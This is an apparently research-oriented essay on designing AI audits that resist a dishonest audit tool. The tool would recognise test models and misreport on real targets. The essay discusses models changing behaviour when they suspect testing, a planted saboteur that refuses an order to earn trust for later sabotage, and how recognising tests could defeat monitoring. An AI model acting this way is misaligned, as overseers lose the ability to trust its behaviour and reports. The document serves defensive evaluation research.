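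There is evidence that recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic identified an internal feature for fake or suspicious content. Over the course of training, this feature had become more active on prompts designed to tempt the model into misbehaving. When researchers suppressed it, misbehaviour increased. In one scenario, the unaltered model refused to train a system on user data marked "do not use", but with the feature suppressed it used the data while acknowledging that this broke the rules. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a commentary on interpretability research, reports that suppressing this model's awareness of being tested raised a misalignment score from 0% to 8%.

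Even with its awareness of being tested suppressed, Sonnet 4.5 behaved at least about as well as earlier Claude models. Without any intervention, the features only weakly predicted which of 1,000 responses would be misaligned. Anthropic notes that the result need not involve strategic deception, since suspecting a test might remind a model of its principles. In Opus 4.6, suppressing this awareness modestly increased some kinds of misbehaviour, according to a passage quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.6*. Anthropic suggested that suspecting a test might be part of how the model recognises attempts at misuse, in which case suppressing that suspicion would make the model look worse than it is in real use.

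One of the planted saboteurs in Treutlein and colleagues' audit was more calculating. When given an unauthorised order to deploy another AI model, it considered whether the situation was a trap. It refused after noting that refusing might earn it trust and more freedom to sabotage later. Because this model was trained to sabotage, the example shows only that current models can reason this way, and is little evidence of how often an ordinary model would.

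Cars and language models have both recognised that they were being tested and behaved differently as a result. A dishonest audit tool would instead have to recognise whether the model it receives is a test model. A language model can often judge a prompt by its wording, but a test model may receive the same prompt as a real target and differ from it only in its weights or activations. None of the rates above measures how often an audit tool can recognise a test model.

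The natural language autoencoder comes closest to connecting the two. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, its description of Opus 4.6's activations sometimes named the benchmark. An audit tool can thus already detect a model's suspicion that it is being tested. If evaluators used recognisable prompts on test models and ordinary traffic on real targets, a dishonest tool could use that suspicion to decide when to report accurately, without recognising the model itself.

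## Test designs that reduce the value of recognition

An evaluator can remove that clue by sending the same prompts to test models and real targets. Other changes to how evaluators make and submit test models can remove more clues, or make the test record matter less. Nobody appears to have tried any of these changes on a tool built to recognise tests, so the evidence comes from statistics, medicine and audits in which the auditor had no reason to cheat.

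### Real data with a planted truth

Statisticians testing an analysis method have a similar problem. Real data come without a known right answer, and data from a random number generator may be much simpler than real data. *Plasmode simulation* plants a known truth in real data. *Statistical Plasmode Simulations* (Schreck, Saadati and colleagues, 2023) traces the term to work by Cattell and Jaspers in the 1960s. In a laboratory version, biologists divide real samples at random into two groups and add a known amount of one RNA molecule, which a sound method should detect. In the statistical version, researchers draw patients at random from a real database, keep their recorded ages and illnesses, and calculate a new outcome for each from a formula with a chosen treatment effect. This preserves the complicated links between age and illness, but researchers can only study situations that the database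 contains.

*LLM GerryMandering* (Rahul, Jalihal et al., 2026) used this approach to test methods that look for bias in language models against people with particular combinations of identities. The researchers started from real answers that three models gave about 10,000 invented people, kept the effect of each identity, and removed any extra effect of combining two. Any combination flagged after that was a false alarm, and a common method flagged an average of 66 out of 738. When the researchers planted combined effects, their own method found 84% of them and a repaired version of the common method found 32%. They could not have identified the false alarms or missed effects in the original answers, because nobody knows which combinations matter there.

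Planting a known truth badly can make a good method look inaccurate. *A cautionary note for plasmode simulation studies* (Shaw, Gruber and colleagues, 2025) examines a popular procedure that draws each patient together with the treatment that patient really received, so every copy of a patient has the same treatment. Some methods assume that any patient could have received either treatment, and the procedure breaks this assumption even when the original data satisfy it. In one simulation, two such methods appeared at least ten times as biased as they did when the researchers also drew the treatment at random. Methods without the assumption performed about the same either way, so the procedure distorted the ranking of methods. Planted structure can also make good interpretability tools look worse than they are, as the small gradients in InterpBench models may have done.

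### Planting a flaw in a copy of the real target

For an audit, the evaluator would make copies of the target, the model a company is about to release, and plant a known flaw in each copy. The copies match the target in size, architecture, training history and writing style, so a tool can't use any of these to recognise them as tests. They also keep the target's existing flaws.

The closest worked case comes from medicine. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, trained eight models to predict death or disability after a stroke and made three flawed copies of each. If $f(x)$ is the original model's prediction for patient $x$, expressed as log-odds, the flawed copy predicts

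$$f'(x) = f(x) + \delta(x).$$

In some copies, $\delta$ was −1 for patients who met two or three conditions, such as a minimum age and high blood pressure. This lowers a predicted risk of 30% to about 14%. Other copies reversed the effect of an established risk factor or added a jump in risk at an arbitrary point.

GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI, audited all 32 models three times each, using only queries. It found the flaw in 69 of the 72 runs on copies with a planted flaw. The three runs on each copy always agreed, so the result amounts to 23 successes in 24 copies (95% confidence interval 80% to 99%). Copies of real models can therefore provide a usable answer key, but the study did not test whether a dishonest auditor could have recognised them.

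Liu and Yang could add $\delta$ with separate code because the auditor never saw the models' files. A tool that reads files would easily find such code. In a language model, the evaluator has to install the flaw by training, and that last training step is the main remaining sign that the flaw was planted. Each copy also requires a training run, and the evaluator needs the weights before release, which a company may refuse to give an outsider.

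### A matching last step for the real target

An evaluator could disguise the last training step by giving the real target a harmless one of the same kind. For example, if the copies are trained to favour one hotel chain using 5,000 documents and rank-16 LoRA, the target would be trained with the same settings on 5,000 hotel documents that favour no chain. A tool that looks for a low-rank change, or for a constant bias towards hotels, would find it in both the copies and the target.

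Nobody knows how close the match has to be. *SilentCall* (2026), a paper on backdoors in AI agents, describes a weight audit that compares a suspect model with a harmless one trained by the same recipe, but it does not test how much mismatch the audit tolerates. It warns that a developer's description of the suspect's recipe may be false. An evaluator who carries out both training steps avoids this problem.

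The harmless step also changes the model under audit. Further fine-tuning can erase planted behaviours, as described earlier, and might erase a real flaw too. The tool would then correctly find nothing in the altered model, while the product still had the flaw. Releasing the altered version would remove this mismatch, but a company might not want to change its product for a test.

A tool could also pass without recognising any model as a test, by reporting only the flaws taught in the last training step. With the weights from before that step, it could find those flaws using the methods for reading fine-tuning differences described earlier. An outside builder doesn't have those weights for an unreleased target, so withholding the reference model protects these tests better than it protects tests based on public models. The evaluator should also plant the particular flaw a tool might hide,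 because a tool that reports planted flattery may still hide a model's loyalty to the tool's builder.

### One blinded stream

Test copies and the real target should reach the tool in one stream, in random order, with coded names and no identifying metadata. Liu and Yang gave their models random identifiers and used the same prompt for all models of one kind and outcome, without mentioning planted flaws. Before the first run, they still found that when one of the auditor's queries failed, the error message exposed the code that added the flaw. They removed those lines and checked that every flawed model answered in the same form as its original. Afterwards they searched all 1,219 calls from the main runs and found no attempt to look inside a model.

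Blinding takes little effort, but leaks like this one are easy to miss. File size, loading time and number format could all reveal that a model is a test. A third party could hold the list of codes so that the people running the tool cannot reveal it. In the UK AI Security Institute's sandbagging game, Taylor and colleagues gave a similar role to a referee, who enforced the rules on both teams and judged their evidence.

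The value of blinding is easiest to calculate in the ideal case. Suppose a stream contains 20 planted copies and one real target with the same flaw, and no sign separates them. If the tool remembers earlier models, its builder can have it misreport on exactly one, and that one will be the target with probability 1/21, or 4.8%. Without memory, the tool can only misreport on each model with some probability $p$. The chance that it misreports on the target and reports truthfully on all the copies is

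$$p(1-p)^{20},$$

which is never more than 1.8%. Random order matters mainly for a tool with memory, which could otherwise learn when to expect the target.

### Tests for a single use

Copies of a new target are themselves new. Evaluators who also want test models that don't depend on one target should keep them unpublished and use each only once, so that no builder can store their fingerprints. Reusing a secret model still reveals information, because builders can use each score they receive to tune the next version.

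The test models should come from many training recipes, and their makers should have no contact with the tool builder. Otherwise, a builder who learns the recipe can produce similar models and look for traces they share. Testing ten tools a year on 20 new models each would require 200 models a year, while AuditBench has 56. A new recipe adds more evidence than another model made with an existing recipe, but it is harder to supply.

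Secrecy prevents outsiders from checking whether the planted behaviours are present. Liu and Yang recorded their answer key in a private repository before the first run and published the models, key and replies afterwards. Others can now check the result, but the 24 flawed copies are no longer suitable for a blind test.

### Frozen tools and proofs of execution

The evaluator freezes a tool by taking a final copy of its code and weights before testing begins and running that copy on every model. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) similarly recommends that auditors checking published studies fix the model version, random seeds, hardware, code version and evaluation data. Freezing prevents the builder from changing the tool between the tests and the real audit. Cutting the network connection prevents the builder from telling the tool which model it has received, and starting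 each run afresh clears the tool's memory of earlier runs.

The evaluator should also control the clock the tool reads. The backdoors in *SilentCall* used the date as a trigger, and a dishonest tool could give accurate results until testing ended. None of these measures removes a recognition step already built into the tool. They are also hard to apply to a tool that relies on a commercial language model. Liu and Yang saved GPT-6 Astra's replies but note that such models change.

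A company that refuses to share its weights would have to run the frozen tool itself, and the evaluator would need evidence that it had. Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *ExpProof*, built a system for a similar case, in which a bank explains loan decisions without revealing its model:

1. The bank publishes a cryptographic commitment to its model's weights. The commitment reveals nothing about the weights, but the bank cannot change them later without detection.
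2. A customer submits an application. The bank returns a decision, an explanation and a zero-knowledge proof, which lets the customer verify a calculation without seeing the secret numbers in it.
3. The customer checks the proof. If it is valid, the bank used the committed model and followed the agreed explanation method.

The method, LIME, queries the model on many slightly altered versions of the application and fits a simple weighted sum to the answers. The bank and the customer both contribute to the random numbers that determine these versions, so the bank cannot choose a sample that suits it. Generating a proof for standard LIME took at most about 1.5 minutes, and checking it took about 0.12 seconds. However, the neural networks had only two layers of 16 hidden units, or fewer than 1,000 weights, while a 70-billion-parameter language model is tens of millions of times larger.

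Speed is not the only obstacle. For an audit tool $T$ and a model $m$, a valid proof establishes that the report $y$ satisfies

$$y = T(m).$$

If $T$ is the dishonest tool from the first section, it is designed to print "clean" for a real target, and the proof will be valid. The proof would expose a company that swapped the tool or the model, but not a tool designed to treat tests differently from real targets. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge a related limit in their system, which cannot prevent a bank from training the model itself to produce innocent explanations.

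### Tools simple enough to read

An evaluator who can read the tool's code may be able to find its recognition step. Bordt and colleagues think that code review could in principle expose some explicit attacks on explanation methods. Code review is much less useful against a builder who chooses among defensible settings and datasets, because the reviewer has no correct choice to compare them with. For example, a reviewer would suspect a line of code that searches for the name PRISM-4, but might not suspect a training set that happens to favour test models.

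Code review also fails if the tool contains a large neural network, because the network's weights are as hard to interpret as the target's and could contain an undetectable backdoor. The evaluator could require a simpler tool. They can read all of a short program, but even a linear probe has thousands of weights with no obvious meaning, and some may respond to traces left by planting the structure.

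Liu and Yang wrote a script that searched for flaws by fixed rules, and it found all 24, one more than GPT-6 Astra. The script had an advantage because they knew which three kinds of flaw to look for and gave it a list of established risk factors. Readable tools like this one are therefore most promising where an evaluator can specify the flaw in advance, which is hardest for the concealed behaviours that auditors worry about most.

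### Checking claims on the real target

An evaluator can check a tool's claims by experimenting on the real target. If an experiment confirms a claim, the evaluator can believe it regardless of how the tool performed on test models. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) automates such experiments for unmodified language models. Its system, CHIVE, collects responses to ordinary prompts, picks out unexpected behaviours, and has an AI agent edit the prompt to find the cause.

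In one case, Google's Gemma 3 27B misdescribed a short program that produces random numbers, giving the range of results as 2 to 9 instead of 2 to 11. The agent suspected that the parameter names "max" and "min" had caused the error. Gemma made the mistake in 26 of 30 responses with those names, but in only one of 30 after the agent renamed the parameters "a" and "b".

An investigation of this kind costs about $1 to $2 with a leading model as the agent, and can cost less than a tenth of that with a cheaper model. Karvonen and colleagues point out that the measured results are valid however capable the agent is. They would also be valid if the agent were dishonest, as long as the evaluator ran the experiments.

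The study also gives a reason to distrust good results on test models. Activation oracles, natural language autoencoders and sparse autoencoders have all helped in audits of fine-tuned models, but in this study none of them helped an agent predict whether changing the prompt would change a model's behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that planted behaviours appear in the activations as something absent from the prompt, whereas natural ones depend on a feature of the prompt. The tools usually detected both that feature and the behaviour, but not the connection between them. They may also have done worse because predicting the effect of an edit is a different task from finding a hidden behaviour.

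Experiments catch false claims much better than omissions, because a claim gives researchers something to test. Liu and Yang checked 1,089 of GPT-6 Astra's reports against the models, and 60% failed a test fixed in advance. Most of the failures described real effects that were too small to pass, but 15% of all checked reports described something the researchers could not find in the model. GPT-6 Astra also missed one reversed risk factor in all three runs, so there was no claim about it to check. The researchers knew of the omission only because they had planted the flaw.

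Some claims are also hard to test, such as the claim that an unspoken suspicion of being tested caused a behaviour. A builder who knows the evaluator will check every claim has a reason to make the tool omit flaws instead of inventing them.

An evaluator could look for omissions in the tool's report by investigating the real target independently. A hundred investigations would cost about $100 to $200. Any confirmed behaviour that falls within the tool's task but is missing from its report would be an omission. This method would work only for behaviours that ordinary prompts bring out.

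### One audit from start to finish

Suppose a travel company is about to release a chatbot, and an evaluator fears that it secretly steers users towards the company's own hotels. An outside firm has supplied the audit tool. The evaluator trains 20 copies of the chatbot to favour those hotels, using five recipes, and confirms that each copy does so. The evaluator also makes five versions of the real target, one for each recipe, with a matching harmless step. All 25 models go to the frozen tool in random order, under coded names.

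| Step | Failure it can catch | Failure that can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Plant the feared flaw in copies of the target | The tool misses this flaw, or recognises tests by size, architecture or style | The tool reports only recently trained flaws |
| Give the target matching harmless steps | The tool recognises tests by the presence of recent fine-tuning | The extra training erases a real flaw |
| Submit all models in one blinded stream | The tool recognises tests by name or order | A leak that the evaluator has missed |
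| Compare the reports on the five target versions | The tool's report depends on irrelevant details | The tool makes the same false report five times |
| Test each claim on the original chatbot | The tool invents or exaggerates a flaw | The tool omits a flaw |

Suppose the tool finds the favouritism in all 20 copies and reports that the real chatbot recommends the company's hotels to people on business trips. The evaluator sends the original chatbot 30 requests that mention a business trip and the same 30 requests without that mention. If the chatbot recommends the company's hotels in 24 of the first set and 4 of the second, the claim is well supported. Because the test uses the original chatbot, the harmless training can't be the cause.

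If the tool reports that the chatbot is clean, the planted copies can still serve as positive controls for the evaluator's own search. *The Mask Is Not the Model* (2026), which concerns a different kind of model audit, accepts a clean verdict only if a positive control passes on the same loaded model. A planted copy is close to the original, though not quite the same model. If 200 questions about hotels expose the favouritism in every copy and show none in the original, the chatbot probably doesn't have a flaw as conspicuous as the planted one. It could still have a flaw that appears only with a trigger missing from the questions.

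### A builder who knows the design

A builder who knows how the evaluator makes these tests can adapt the tool. In the hotel example, the adapted tool might look for subtle differences between the effects of biased and neutral documents, or omit every flaw that seems to predate the last training step. Keeping the design secret may delay this, but evaluators cannot count on secrecy for long.

However, weaker signs force the builder to accept a greater risk that the tool will be exposed. Suppose the tool gives each flawed model a score, and the scores for tests and for real targets follow bell curves of equal width. The builder sets the cutoff so that the tool has a 90% chance of recognising all 20 tests. If the average scores are three standard deviations apart, the tool can misreport on 67% of flawed real targets. If better tests reduce that gap to one standard deviation, the figure falls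 to 6%. To misreport on half of the flawed real targets with the smaller gap, the builder would have to accept a 97% chance that the tool mistakes at least one test for a real target and is exposed.

These figures depend on the overlap between the curves, and they would not apply if the builder found a sign that occurs only in real targets. An outside builder would have trouble finding such a sign, because it would need the target's weights to make copies to practise on. The company that trained the target has those weights, so if it also supplies the tool, it can make as many practice copies as it needs.
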